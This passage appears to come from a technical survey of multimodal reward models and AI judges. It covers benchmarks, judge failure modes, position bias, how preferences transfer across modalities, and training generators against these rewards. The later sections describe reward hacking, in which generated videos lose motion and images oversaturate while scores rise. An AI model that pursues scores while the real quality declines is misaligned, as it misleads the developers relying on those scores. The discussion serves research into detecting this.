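| Qwen-Omni-7B | Recording | 74.0% | 71.6% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Recording | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Caption by Qwen2-Audio | 67.4% | 59.0% |

GPT-4o, which read about the sound, came within two points of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which heard it. With better captions, the gap fell to 0.7 points. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so this is effectively a tie. (The paper's running text gives GPT-4o 82.5%, but that is its accuracy in only one of the two orders.)

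One explanation is that the captions contain the information needed to answer these questions. A caption that mentions a drum beat is enough to identify the drums, and the judge doesn't have to assess how well they were played. But the last column suggests that the stronger judges often didn't need the captions either. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 3.1 points without the sound, and GPT-4o lost 2.5 points compared with its score on the weaker captions.

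Removing the picture instead lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 5.2 points, to 78.6%. It can therefore answer most of the questions with either the sound or the picture missing, which suggests that many of them don't require both. The wording of some answers may reveal which one is correct. In one published example, the question is what a man does after catching a fish. The chosen answer works through the options and concludes that he releases it. The rejected answer says that the video doesn't show what happens next, so none of the options can be confirmed. A judge could choose correctly there without seeing or hearing anything. Chan and colleagues tested the judges without sound and without pictures, but didn't remove both at once, which would have shown how often this happens.

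*Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about tests of omni-modal models in general. When the picture alone is enough to answer a question, a high score overstates how well a model combines pictures with sound.

Some of the smaller judges depend more on sound. InternVL3-8B lost 12.7 points without captions and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 8.4, perhaps because they are worse at inferring the answer from the picture. Judges do best with everything available, as Chan and colleagues say. But a strong judge's score on this benchmark is weak evidence that it can assess sound well, so the score is a poor basis for choosing a judge of sound.

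Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead also depends on comparing the answers side by side. When judges scored each answer separately, Gemini's accuracy fell to 71.9%, behind GPT-4o at 75.3% and the small open model Ola-7B at 75.8%. Ties counted as errors, so a judge that often gives both answers the same score does badly on this version.

### Three kinds of failure

Chan and colleagues illustrate three ways in which judges go wrong, using the judges' own written reasoning.

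In a perception failure, the judge misidentifies what is in the recording or picture. In the question about instruments, the recording is a drum beat, and the correct answer picks the drums. Qwen-Omni-7B rejected that answer, claiming it had mistaken the sound for a drum beat, and preferred one that picked a French horn.

In a modality dominance failure, the judge relies on one modality and neglects the other. In one example, the question was whether water is making a sound in a recording that contains constant splashing. Qwen-Omni-7B preferred the answer "no", for which the stated reason was that the video showed no splashes.

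In a cross-modal fusion failure, the judge identifies both sources correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from them. In one example, a video shows a man and a puppy playing in the sea, and the audio has waves and a woman's voice. Gemini 2.5 Flash decided that the two didn't match because no woman appears in the video, but she could easily be holding the camera.

The paper's text describes the first two cases the other way round, with brass music mistaken for drums and a caption about sound overriding the picture. The figure is more reliable because it reproduces the judges' reasoning. These are single examples, and the team doesn't estimate how common each failure is.

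Other evidence suggests that vision commonly dominates, at least when models answer questions themselves. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) includes results on AVHBench, the source of 557 of Chan and colleagues' questions. On questions about whether a sound is present, Gemini 1.5 Flash detected 94.7% of the sounds that were there, but only 57.9% of its "yes" answers were correct. The figures for Qwen2.5-Omni were 98.8% and 60.8%. Both models often reported sounds that weren't in the recording, as one would expect if they were guessing from the video.

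### Position bias

To measure position bias, Chan and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and divided the difference between the two accuracies by their average. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.2% in one order and 81.5% in the other, a bias of 5.6%, the largest among the omni-modal models. GPT-4o with the weaker captions had a bias of 1.7%.

This measure can miss a biased judge. If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer will score 50% in both orders, and its measured bias will be zero. *AudioJudge* avoids this problem by counting how often a judge gives the same verdict after the answers swap places.

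Chan and colleagues also suggest that extra information makes judges more sensitive to order, because bias often fell when they removed a modality. Their results don't support a general rule in either direction. Bias fell in all five omni-modal models they tested without sound, but it rose in ten of the 13 vision-language models when they removed the captions. InternVL3-8B's bias, for example, rose from 1.4% to 7.9%.

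*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* criticises Jin and colleagues' benchmark for judging pairs in a single pass, which leaves position bias uncontrolled. It also objects that the responses average only 133 tokens, while current video models write out long reasoning before they answer. Its own benchmark for answers about video, VURB, uses responses averaging 1,143 tokens and takes a majority vote over several judgements.

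### Whether the score predicts usefulness

Chan and colleagues checked their benchmark against best-of-N sampling. MiniCPM-o-2.6 generated up to 16 answers to each question, and judges from different parts of the ranking picked the best. With 16 answers, the judges' benchmark scores correlated with the accuracy of their picks at 0.94 on OmniBench and 0.72 on DailyOmni.

The correlation with DailyOmni is more useful because DailyOmni supplied none of the benchmark's questions. OmniBench supplied 281, so a high correlation there is unsurprising. However, with fewer than eight judges, a correlation of 0.72 could plausibly be due to chance. The judges also vary widely in strength, which helps produce a high correlation, as with Multimodal RewardBench 2. The result is a reason to avoid judges near the bottom of the ranking, but not to prefer Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-4o.

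*You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces two benchmarks that are closer to this use, one for images and one for video, in which the judge ranks several responses at once. The paper's best model, with 4 billion parameters, picked the best of four video responses 50.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If picking the best response meant winning three independent comparisons, 50.7% would correspond to about 80% accuracy on each one. Errors on the same set of responses tend to be correlated, so the true accuracy per comparison is probably somewhat lower.

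### Newer models

All three broad benchmarks tested models that developers have since replaced. The newest commercial judge is Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Jin and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.0 Flash in Pu and colleagues', and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Chan and colleagues', all from 2025. Scores for newer models, such as the image results for Gemini 3 Pro, come mainly from narrower tests.

Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, on generated videos with sound in two pilot studies of 200 pairs each. In the first, the clips came from different generators, one clearly better than the other, and Gemini agreed with the annotators on 80% of the pairs. In the second, one generator made both clips from the same prompt with different random seeds, and agreement fell to 60%, though sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere from about 53% to 67%. Close pairs are evidently still difficult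 for a newer model, as they are for judges of images and speech.

### Which tasks the benchmarks leave out

Developers can't reliably compare a judge's accuracy across modalities using scores from separate tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on Chan and colleagues' questions, 69.1% on SpeechJudge's recordings and 61.8% on SDiaReward's dialogues. Guessing would score 50% on all three, but the teams selected their pairs differently. Chan's team favoured answers that a panel of models agreed about, while SpeechJudge removed pairs in which one recording had many more word errors than the other. Some of the 15-point gap between those two scores may therefore come from the difficulty of the pairs rather than the modality.

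The table shows the number of pairs for each task in the three benchmarks and in Multimodal RewardBench 2, and gives an example of a narrower test where one exists. None of the four broad benchmarks has a separate task for speech, music or spoken replies. Pu and colleagues report one score for all audio generated from text. Chan's benchmark appears in only one row, and Judge Anything is the only other broad benchmark in that row.

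| Task | Jin and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | Pu and colleagues | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Narrower test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer to a text prompt | 417 | – | 200 | – | – |
| Answer about an image | 528 | – | 200 | 1,000 | VL-RewardBench |
| Answer about a video | 443 | – | 200 | – | *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* |
| Answer about a sound | 357 | – | 200 | – | – |
| Answer about sound and vision together | – | 1,375 | 200 | – | – |
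| Image from text | 509 | – | 200 | 1,000 | HPDv3 |
| Edited image | 229 | – | 200 | 1,000 | EditReward-Compass |
| Text mixed with images | – | – | – | 1,000 | – |
| Video from text | 529 | – | 200 | – | VideoGen-RewardBench |
| Video from an image or a sound | – | – | 400 | – | – |
| Edited video | – | – | 200 | – | – |
| Audio from text | 411 | – | 200 | – | RELATE |
| Audio to fit an image or video | – | – | 400 | – | – |
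| Edited audio | – | – | 200 | – | – |
| 3D object from text | 302 | – | – | – | – |
| Speech, as a separate task | – | – | – | – | SpeechJudge |
| Music, as a separate task | – | – | – | – | CMI-RewardBench |
| Spoken reply | – | – | – | – | SpeakBench |
| Video generated with its own sound | – | – | – | – | Huang and colleagues |

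## Whether preferences learned in one modality carry over to another

Developers who have many text and image preferences but few for sound would like the data they have to make up for the shortage. People cite three kinds of result as evidence that it can. A judge may work on a modality that its preference training left out. Training on several modalities together may make a judge better at each one. Judges that are good at one task may also tend to be good at another, but this isn't evidence of transfer, since it could arise because some models are better at everything. Transfer is an effect of training, so testing for it means training a judge on one kind of preference and measuring its performance on another.

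### A judge of sound with no audio preferences

The most direct test uses Omni-RewardModel-BT, a discriminative reward model that Jin and colleagues trained on 317,000 pairs of texts, images and videos. None of the pairs involved audio. The base model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, could already process audio, and the team left its audio encoder unchanged. The experiment therefore tests whether learning to rank texts, images and videos helps a model rank sounds that it can already process.

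Training raised accuracy on generated audio from 21.9% to 64.0% with ties included, and from 54.8% to 66.4% with ties excluded. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 60.9% with ties excluded. The improvement is 42 points with ties and 12 without because the judges handle ties differently.

Jin and colleagues set the trained judge's tie threshold to maximize accuracy on the benchmark's own labels, while the base model has to declare ties in writing. Converting the published percentages into numbers of correct answers suggests that fitting the threshold to the test labels does not explain the 42-point gain.

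| Judge | Correct, ties excluded (396 pairs) | Correct, ties included (411 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, before training | 217 | 90 |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | 263 | 263 |

The trained judge has the same number of correct answers in both columns, so the best threshold was almost certainly zero, which means the judge never declared a tie and got all 15 tied pairs wrong. The base model lost 127 correct answers, most likely by declaring too many ties. If it had kept its forced choices, it would have scored 217 out of 411, or 52.8%, which is 11 points below the trained judge's 64.0%.

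The same calculation works for the other eight tasks, and tuning the threshold added at most five correct answers on each. Choosing a threshold using the test labels is bad practice, but it did little harm here. The scores without ties still show more clearly what training changed.

The 396 items come from only about 137 pairs of clips, so the 12-point improvement is less certain than it would be with 396 independent items. In the worst case, a judge would get either all or none of the items for each pair right, and the margin of error would be about 12 points, as large as the improvement. The true margin is probably smaller. The result also may not hold for sounds from generators newer than Tango.

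The before-and-after comparison also changes the scoring method along with the training. The base model received both clips in one prompt and wrote a verdict, while the trained judge scores each clip separately with a value head. GPT-4o-Audio was poor at comparing separate clips in one prompt in *AudioJudge*'s tests. MiniCPM-o-2.6 may have the same weakness, in which case some of the gain comes from scoring the clips separately.

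The result shows that the trained judge uses the sound. The two clips in each pair share a prompt and criterion and differ only in the recording, so a judge that ignored the recordings would score 50%. The rise in accuracy on answers about audio, from 69.8% to 75.4%, doesn't show this, because those answers are text and a judge could improve by getting better at evaluating text.

### Written answers and generated media need different training

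Jin and colleagues also trained the same base model on parts of their data, which shows where the improvements come from. One version learned only from text pairs, another only from answers about images, and a third only from generated images and videos. The table gives accuracy with ties excluded.

| Task | Base model | Text pairs | Answers about images | Generated images and video | All the data |
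|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 74.0% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 59.8% | 85.8% |
| Answers about images | 66.0% | 67.2% | 73.7% | 55.3% | 72.8% |
| Answers about video | 71.6% | 76.8% | 77.9% | 59.7% | 79.5% |
| Answers about audio | 69.8% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 63.5% | 75.4% |
| Generated images | 58.5% | 51.5% | 47.6% | 67.8% | 67.1% |
| Generated video | 61.2% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| Generated audio | 54.8% | 58.1% | 63.6% | 58.8% | 66.4% |
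| Generated 3D objects | 54.9% | 56.1% | 58.0% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| Edited images | 48.8% | 59.9% | 61.4% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| Average | 62.2% | 64.2% | 66.4% | 64.6% | 73.7% |

Whether preferences carried over depended more on the form of the response than on the modality of the input. Training on text preferences improved the judge on every kind of written answer, including answers about video and audio, but made it worse on generated images and video. Training on generated images and video improved the judge on those outputs but lowered its accuracy on written answers by 6 to 14 points. Preferences about answers to questions about images were as useful as text preferences for judging plain text, but training on them lowered accuracy on generated images by 11 points.

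Preferences could carry over from one modality to another if a judge learns what to look for in a response. Good answers about photographs and recordings share many qualities, such as being accurate and covering what the user asked. A developer who wants to judge answers about sound can therefore expect some benefit from text data, the most plentiful kind. Few of these shared qualities help with choosing between two generated pictures.

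Including ties in the scores overstates the gain on generated video and understates the loss on text. With ties, the generated images and videos seem to raise accuracy on generated video from 39.7% to 64.8%, a gain of 25 points, and to lower accuracy on text from 61.4% to 52.3%, a loss of 9. Without ties, the gain is 12 points and the loss is 14, so the two effects are about the same size.

Generated audio doesn't fit the pattern. Answers about images raised accuracy on it by 9 points, while preferences about generated pictures, which one would expect to help most because both are generated media, raised it by only 4, about the same as text pairs did. The set of answers about images is about twice as large as either of the others, which may partly explain the difference. The test also contains few clips, so chance may have played a part.

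Five of the nine tasks had no training pairs: answers about video, answers about audio, generated audio, 3D objects and edited images. Training on all the data raised accuracy on all five. The largest gain was 23 points on 3D objects, but the judge receives each object as pictures, so preferences about pictures apply almost directly. That gain is therefore not evidence that preferences transfer well to unfamiliar modalities.

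### What the written criteria contributed

Like every item in the benchmark, about 69,000 of the training pairs came with a written criterion. Jin and colleagues trained another version without these pairs, using only general preferences. It averaged 65.9% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for the full model.

The loss was largest on written answers. Accuracy fell to 62.3% on plain text and 59.3% on answers about audio, both more than 10 points below the untrained base model. The judge had presumably learned a fixed standard for a good answer and applied it even when the criterion was different, such as preferring a simple explanation to a detailed one. With the criterion pairs, it scored 75.4% on answers about audio. So the improvement on that task seems to depend on learning to follow written criteria, which the judge could learn from text and pictures alone.

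On generated audio, the version without criterion pairs scored 66.2%, only one correct answer fewer than the full model. Perhaps the criteria for sounds mostly cover qualities that general preferences already reflect, such as clear speech. They are the shortest in the benchmark, averaging about 11 tokens compared with 30 for 3D objects. Whatever the judge learned that helps it rank sounds came from general preferences about other media, but the experiment doesn't show what that was.

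Preferences can also fail to carry over between questions in the same modality. On VL-RewardBench, a test of answers about images, Omni-RewardModel-BT scored 89.3% on detecting hallucinations but only 50.8% on general instructions. The model's largest source of image data was a set designed to reduce hallucination. (The October 2025 preprint gave 81.5% for general instructions. The conference version corrected several category scores but kept the overall accuracy of 76.3%.) If preferences about hallucination don't make a model good at judging other answers about images, developers can't assume that they will make it good at judging music.

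### Joint training mostly avoids the losses

Jin and colleagues conclude that training on a mix of modalities generalises much better than training on one. The averages support this, with 73.7% for the mixture and at most 66.4% for any single source. But an average over nine tasks favours a judge with no weak areas, and training on any single source lowered performance on some tasks.

A stricter test is to compare the mixture with the best single source for each task. On the four kinds of task that had training data, the mixture matched the best single source on text and scored less than a point lower on each of the other three. Adding text data to image data didn't make the judge better at images. The mixture gave one model nearly all the benefits of three separate ones, which is useful to anyone who wants to run a single judge, but is a weaker result than each modality helping the others.

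The five tasks without training data provide slightly more evidence of mutual benefit. The mixture beat the best single source by 2.8 points on generated audio, 1.6 on answers about video and 0.9 on answers about audio. These differences amount to 11, 6 and 3 correct answers, so they could easily be noise.

*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) presents UnifiedReward, a model that learns to judge both understanding and generation tasks for images and video. The paper argues that learning to assess images should help the model assess video, because it will understand individual frames better, and reports that the tasks do help one another.

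Jin and colleagues tested both UnifiedReward and its base model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, so their results provide an independent check on how far UnifiedReward's training carried over.

| Task | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about video | 53.4% | 79.5% |
| Generated video | 51.7% | 79.8% |
| Generated images | 51.9% | 68.9% |
| Answers about images | 57.7% | 59.8% |
| Generated 3D objects | 43.9% | 68.6% |
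| Edited images | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| Text answers | 66.7% | 68.6% |

UnifiedReward's training data included no preferences about 3D objects, edits or plain text. It improved by 25 points on 3D objects and hardly at all on the other two. Omni-RewardModel-BT, which has a different base model and training set, made a similar gain on 3D objects, so the gain is unlikely to be an accident. The table can't show whether training on images and video together was better than training on each alone. The base model also scored close to chance on most of these tasks, so almost any useful training would have produced large gains.

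Preferences learned from a small amount of training don't transfer reliably. Jin and colleagues also built Omni-RewardModel-R1, a generative judge, by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on 10,000 pairs from their data. The base model doesn't accept audio, so this version can't be tested on sound. Training raised its accuracy by 5.7 points on generated images and 7.6 on 3D objects, but lowered it by 2.6 points on generated video and 3.4 on answers about video. If the team sampled the data evenly, fewer than 400 of the 10,000 pairs would have been videos.

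### Text first, pictures later

MSRL, the training method that Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, makes more deliberate use of text. Their argument is that much of what a judge needs, such as weighing two responses and reaching a verdict, doesn't depend on the modality. If so, a model can learn it from cheap text preferences and needs only a small number of expensive multimodal pairs afterwards. Training has five steps:

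1. The model imitates text examples with complete written reasons, which teaches it to reason before giving a verdict in the required format.
2. It does reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preferences. The vision encoder and the projector stay frozen, since there are no pictures to learn from.
3. It does reinforcement learning on multimodal pairs in which captions replace the images and videos. The model earns an extra 0.2 points for naming the type of task correctly, and the team mixes in some of the earlier text pairs so that it doesn't forget them.
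4. The caption-trained judge writes several assessments of the same pair. A majority vote decides the verdict. From the assessments that agree with the vote and follow the format, the team keeps the one with the highest confidence. The model then learns to produce both the caption and that assessment from the picture itself.
5. It does reinforcement learning on 20,000 multimodal pairs with the original images and videos.

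In step 3, captions let the model practise the new kinds of task, such as comparing two generated images, while still working in text. Step 4 then trains it to reach the same verdicts from pictures. This step uses the vote as its label, so it needs no human annotation, but the model will also learn any mistake that most of the assessments share.

An earlier reward model for answers about images, RoVRM (2024), also used captions as an intermediate stage. It was trained first on text preferences, then on captions and finally on images, and it outperformed reward models trained on visual preferences alone.

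Wang and colleagues report that MSRL raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 66.6% to 75.9%, and on Multimodal RewardBench from 76.2% to 80.5%. On GenAI-Bench, where the responses are generated media, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.7%. They tested models from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters and found that larger ones benefited more from the text stage.

MSRL's 75.9% on VL-RewardBench is macro accuracy, so it isn't comparable with Omni-RewardModel-BT's 76.3%, which is overall accuracy. Omni-RewardModel-BT's macro accuracy was 66.8%, nine points below MSRL's.

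Removing the text stage lowered MSRL's accuracy on VL-RewardBench to 68.8%, erasing 7.1 of the 9.3 points it had gained. This suggests that text preferences help a model judge images, but the version without the text stage also skipped the initial fine-tuning, in which the model learned to write out its reasons. Some of the 7.1 points may therefore come from that step rather than from the 400,000 preferences. Testing a version that kept the fine-tuning and dropped only the preferences would separate the two effects.

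Even so, MSRL is the better evidence that text can help with other modalities, because its gains extend to generated media. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, training on text alone made the judge worse at generated images and video. MSRL trains on thousands of multimodal pairs after the text, which apparently prevents or reverses that decline. Text preferences are therefore a good starting point if developers then train on some data from the target modality.

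Wang and colleagues describe MSRL as suitable for any multimodal task, but they tested it only on images and video. It could well work for answers about sound, since a caption often contains the information needed to judge them. The caption stage seems less likely to help with synthetic speech, because a transcript leaves out the differences between two readings of the same text. The model would then have to learn most of what it needs in the final stage, and 20,000 pairs might not be enough.

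### Image preferences applied to video

PickScore learned only from still images and scores a video's frames separately, so its accuracy on video is a test of how far image preferences carry over. Jin and colleagues found that, excluding ties, it picked the preferred video 76.0% of the time, compared with 69.6% for generated images. It also did better than GPT-4o (73.2%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (74.3%) on the same videos.

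The edited pairs in IsoVRBench show which parts of image preferences carry over to video, whereas the previous result alone would suggest that they carry over almost perfectly. The table uses scores published by Li and colleagues to compare PickScore with VideoReward, which learned from people's choices between videos.

| What is worse about the second video | PickScore | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|
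| A weaker generator made it | 89.6% | 77.9% |
| One detail doesn't match the prompt | 78.0% | 74.1% |
| The generator used fewer denoising steps | 68.0% | 78.5% |
| The motion between fixed frames is regenerated | 68.3% | 84.7% |
| The motion stutters | 54.2% | 71.6% |
| The segments are in the wrong order | 45.0% | 60.8% |

PickScore is better at the first two comparisons, which a judge can often make from a single frame. A weaker generator tends to produce worse-looking frames, and a jacket of the wrong colour is wrong in every frame. VideoReward leads on all three changes to motion, by 16 to 17 points. Image preferences therefore transfer to the parts of a video that are visible in a still frame.

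Jin and colleagues' videos come from eight generators that differ considerably in quality, so a judge can do well on them without assessing motion. PickScore's 76.0% agreement with people on these videos is therefore weak evidence that a developer could use it to reduce stuttering.

Adding video preferences to the training data doesn't guarantee that a judge learns about motion either. UnifiedReward-2.0, a later version of the jointly trained model, scored 52.6% on segments in the wrong order and 54.3% on stuttering motion, where it barely beat PickScore.

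The parallel with sound is only an analogy, but it suggests that text and image preferences may transfer to qualities that sounds share with other responses, such as whether a dog's bark is present. Judging qualities that exist only in sound, such as an unnatural pause, is most likely to require preferences about sound. Jin and colleagues' generated clips contain sound effects and some speech, but their published scores don't separate the shared qualities from those that exist only in sound.

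### Labelling every modality automatically

*Omni-RRM* (Kong et al., January 2026) gives each modality its own training pairs and has machines choose the better response in each pair, so it doesn't rely on preferences about essays carrying over to recordings. Machine labeling also costs far less than paying listeners.

The weakness of using a model to label preferences is that the model must already be able to judge the material. That is a reasonable assumption for text and for many answers about images, but it did not hold for generated audio, at least among the models Jin and colleagues tested. GPT-4o's audio version picked the preferred clip 53.3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 60.9%, while Omni-RewardModel-BT, which was trained only on preferences in other modalities, reached 66.4%. Labels for generated audio from either of the first two models would therefore have been less accurate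 than Omni-RewardModel-BT's judgments.

Inaccurate labels can still be useful in large numbers if the labelling model's mistakes are random, because the mistakes partly cancel out and the trained judge can become more accurate than the labelling model. Consistent mistakes don't cancel out, so a labelling model that always prefers the louder clip will produce a judge that does the same, and more data will only make that judge more consistent. Labelling errors are a practical concern for speech, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of spoken dialogues had almost no correlation with listeners' ratings in the tests for *GSRM*.

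Newer models are probably better labellers, and developers can check this by comparing a few hundred machine labels with human ones before producing more. If a fault can be added on purpose, developers don't need a labelling model. They can add the fault to a good recording and mark the original as preferred, as Li and colleagues did with video.

A developer could combine transfer with automatic labels by training first on text preferences, then on machine-labelled pairs for each modality, and finally on a small set of human comparisons. SpeechJudge already supplies many more human-labelled pairs for synthetic speech than the 20,000 multimodal ones in MSRL's last stage. Sound effects are harder because both the human labels and the labelling models are weaker.

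### Why correlated scores are weak evidence of transfer

Jin and colleagues also calculated how strongly judges' scores correlate across tasks. The correlations between scores for judging answers to text, image and video prompts range from 0.81 to 0.91. The researchers take this as a sign that reward models learn patterns that generalise across modalities.

Most of the judges behind these correlations had no preference training that could have transferred. Of the 35 judges in the comparison, 30 are general-purpose models that the team simply prompted. Larger or newer models tend to interpret the input more accurately, follow the criterion more closely and make fewer mistakes on every task. For example, with ties included, the 26-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5 beats the 4-billion-parameter version by 7 points on text answers, 6 on answers about images and 8 on answers about video.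 Differences like these produce a high correlation even if learning to judge text does not help a model judge video.

Training experiments can also contradict the correlations. Scores on text answers and generated images have a correlation of +0.27, so judges that are better at one are, if anything, slightly better at the other. Yet training on text pairs raised the base model's accuracy on text by 11 points and lowered its accuracy on generated images by 7. The correlation only shows whether the same models are good at both tasks, so someone deciding what data to buy needs the experiment, which measures how a particular kind of data changes one model.

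The correlations for audio are weaker evidence still, because only six of the judges accept sound. With six judges, a correlation below about 0.8 could plausibly arise by chance, so the correlation of 0.73 between generated audio and text answers in Jin and colleagues' matrix is not strong evidence that good judges of text are also good judges of sound.

This correlation also depends on whether ties are included. The published matrix matches the scores that include ties, and on generated audio those scores mostly reflect how often a model declares a tie. Recalculating from the scores without ties gives a correlation of −0.09. The same change moves the correlation between generated audio and answers about audio from −0.19 to +0.57. Because the sign can change with the scoring rule, developers can't use these correlations to predict whether a model that judges text well will also judge sound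 well.

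## Training generators against these rewards, and the case of video with sound

Most developers who choose a judge want to train a generator with it, but the judge's accuracy on preference pairs doesn't show whether that is safe. Accuracy is an average over outputs that existed before training. Training then pushes the generator toward outputs with high scores, which include both good outputs and ones the judge overrates.

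A simple model gives a sense of the size of the problem. Suppose that a clip's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and that the two follow bell curves with spreads σ_q and σ_e. If s is the amount by which a clip's score exceeds the average, its quality exceeds the average by an expected

s · σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²).

When the judge's errors vary as much as true quality does, it orders 75% of random pairs correctly, about as many as the best video judges on the standard benchmarks. But on average, half of a winning clip's lead in score comes from error. In best-of-N sampling this is the only harm, because the candidates still come from the original generator. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection many times and shifts the generator towards whatever won, so the generator can end up making clips unlike any that annotators rated. The judge's errors on those clips may be far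 larger than its test accuracy suggests. The score can then rise while quality falls, which is called reward hacking.

### Videos that stop moving

In one such case, *CoRe* (2026) trained a video generator against a frozen judge that scores the generator's compressed internal representation of a clip. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, but dynamic degree, a measure of how much movement the videos contain, fell from 68.06 to 27.78, and imaging quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. At step 500, the judge scored generated videos higher than real ones, at 0.753 against 0.554.

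This run already had a safeguard, a second training objective that keeps the generator close to ordinary video data. Without this objective, the videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

Generators probably lose movement because melting limbs and smeared hands mostly appear when something moves, so keeping things still avoids many penalties. Rewarding motion directly doesn't necessarily help. *GraftOOD* (2026) reports the same decline after training on the motion-quality score of VideoReward, which several of these papers call VideoAlign. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), training an editing model against a reward cut motion by 61% on videos with genuine movement. A CLIP measure of how well the result matched the text improved, so a developer tracking only that measure would have missed the problem.

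Image generators fail more visibly. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), HPSv2 scores kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated around step 160. Training against UnifiedReward made the images drift towards an unnatural dark style instead.

The paper attributes part of this to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. If four images score 0.700 and four score 0.702, the higher-scoring four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, just as they would if the scores were 0.6 and 0.8. So once a generator's images all score about the same, the algorithm treats meaningless differences as large ones.

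### Separate scores for picture and sound

Video with sound gives a generator more ways to raise its score. In *OmniNFT*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained LTX-2, an open 19-billion-parameter generator, against five existing scorers. VideoAlign and HPSv3 score the picture, Audiobox Aesthetics scores the sound, and CLAP scores how well the sound matches the text. DeSync estimates how far the sound and picture are out of sync, so a lower score is better.

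None of the five receives the picture, the sound and the prompt together. In the following invented example, scores are relative to the average clip in the group. The prompt is for a clip in which a woman drops a glass and it shatters on the kitchen floor.

| Clip | Picture | Sound | Sound matches text | Synchronisation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glass falls and shatters, in a grainy picture | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
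| She sets the glass down with a clear, well-timed clink | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +1.6 |

The second clip scores much higher even though it depicts the wrong event. VideoAlign and HPSv3 both factor in the prompt, so the missing fall should lower the clip's score, but attractive visuals can offset this.

OmniNFT doesn't actually put everything into one sum. LTX-2 has one branch that generates video and another that generates audio, and the method sends each branch its own total:

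video total = picture + synchronisation, audio total = sound + synchronisation.

If the text match counts as part of the sound, the second clip still wins in both branches, +1.1 to −0.4 and +1.0 to 0.0. Separate totals solve a different problem, which is that a clip's picture and sound often deserve opposite feedback. In 1,400 generated clips, Zhang and colleagues found that the picture and sound rewards pointed in opposite directions nearly half the time, as one would expect if the two were unrelated. In one of their examples, a single shared total gives both branches −0.1, while separate totals give the video branch −0.4 and the audio branch +0.3.

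This change alone reduced DeSync to 0.322, from 0.412 with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the audio quality score fell from 5.52 to 5.40. The team recovered the audio quality by limiting how much the video branch's training signal alters the early audio layers. They also gave extra weight to the parts of the picture that make the sound. With all three changes, DeSync was 0.269, compared with 0.569 for LTX-2 before this training.

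Some of these improvements are hard to interpret, because VideoAlign, CLAP and DeSync serve both as training rewards and as test measures. Measures outside the reward improved by less, such as the similarity between sound and picture according to ImageBind, which rose from 0.232 to 0.262. The match between text and video didn't improve. The published evaluation has no human comparison, so it can't show whether viewers would notice the gains.

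### VA-Judger scores the whole clip

Huang and colleagues trained VA-Judger to replace separate metrics, which they argue miss what people care about in a clip with sound. Given the prompt and two complete clips, it writes a reason and a score from 1 to 10 for each clip on each of VAPref-10K's five dimensions: prompt match, consistency between picture and sound, audio quality, video quality, and completeness. The clip with the higher total wins.

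To get realistic prompts for that dataset's 10,300 comparisons, the team described 10,173 clips from films, television and video sites, and had a language model rewrite the descriptions as requests. Raters chose the better of two generated clips and marked which dimensions had decided it. Training has three stages, starting from Qwen3-Omni:

1. The model imitates Gemini 3.1 Pro's written judgements on 4,390 easy pairs, in which one generator is clearly better. People didn't label these pairs, since Gemini had agreed with them on 80% of such pairs in the first pilot study.
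2. It imitates Gemini's judgements on hard pairs, in which one generator made both clips from the same prompt. Gemini's 60% agreement in the second pilot was too low to rely on, so raters labelled all 9,146. The team kept a judgement only if it picked the rater's clip and scored that clip higher on every dimension the rater had marked. Fewer than half, 4,436, passed.
3. It does reinforcement learning on the hard pairs, with a reward for agreeing with the rater's reasons as well as the verdict.

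The reward in the last stage is

R = ½ (r_answer + r_dimensions),

where r_answer is 1 for picking the rater's clip and 0 otherwise, and r_dimensions is the share of the marked dimensions on which the judge scores that clip higher. Suppose a rater preferred the first clip for its audio quality and its match to the prompt. A judge that picks the first clip but scores it higher only on audio quality gets ½(1 + ½) = 0.75.

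Raters marked only reasons in favour of the winner, so a judge that scores the winner higher on all five dimensions always gets full marks, even when the losing clip had the better sound. In the one complete judgement printed in the paper, the winner leads on every dimension. The separate scores may therefore be less independent than they look, though a single example is weak evidence.

### Familiar and unfamiliar generators

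The table compares VA-Judger with its base model and with automatic metrics. The unfamiliar generators are commercial models that were not in the training data: Kling 2.6, Wan 2.6, Sora 2 and two versions of Veo 3.1.

| Judge | Easy pairs (400) | Hard pairs, familiar generators (250) | Unfamiliar generators (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA-Judger | 76.3% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni, prompted to reason | 63.3% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
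| Seven metrics, average of standardised scores | 67.0% | 58.0% | 52.4% |
| Seven metrics, majority vote | 64.5% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| VideoAlign | 62.3% | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| Audiobox Aesthetics | 58.5% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| CLAP | 51.3% | 52.0% | 66.2% |

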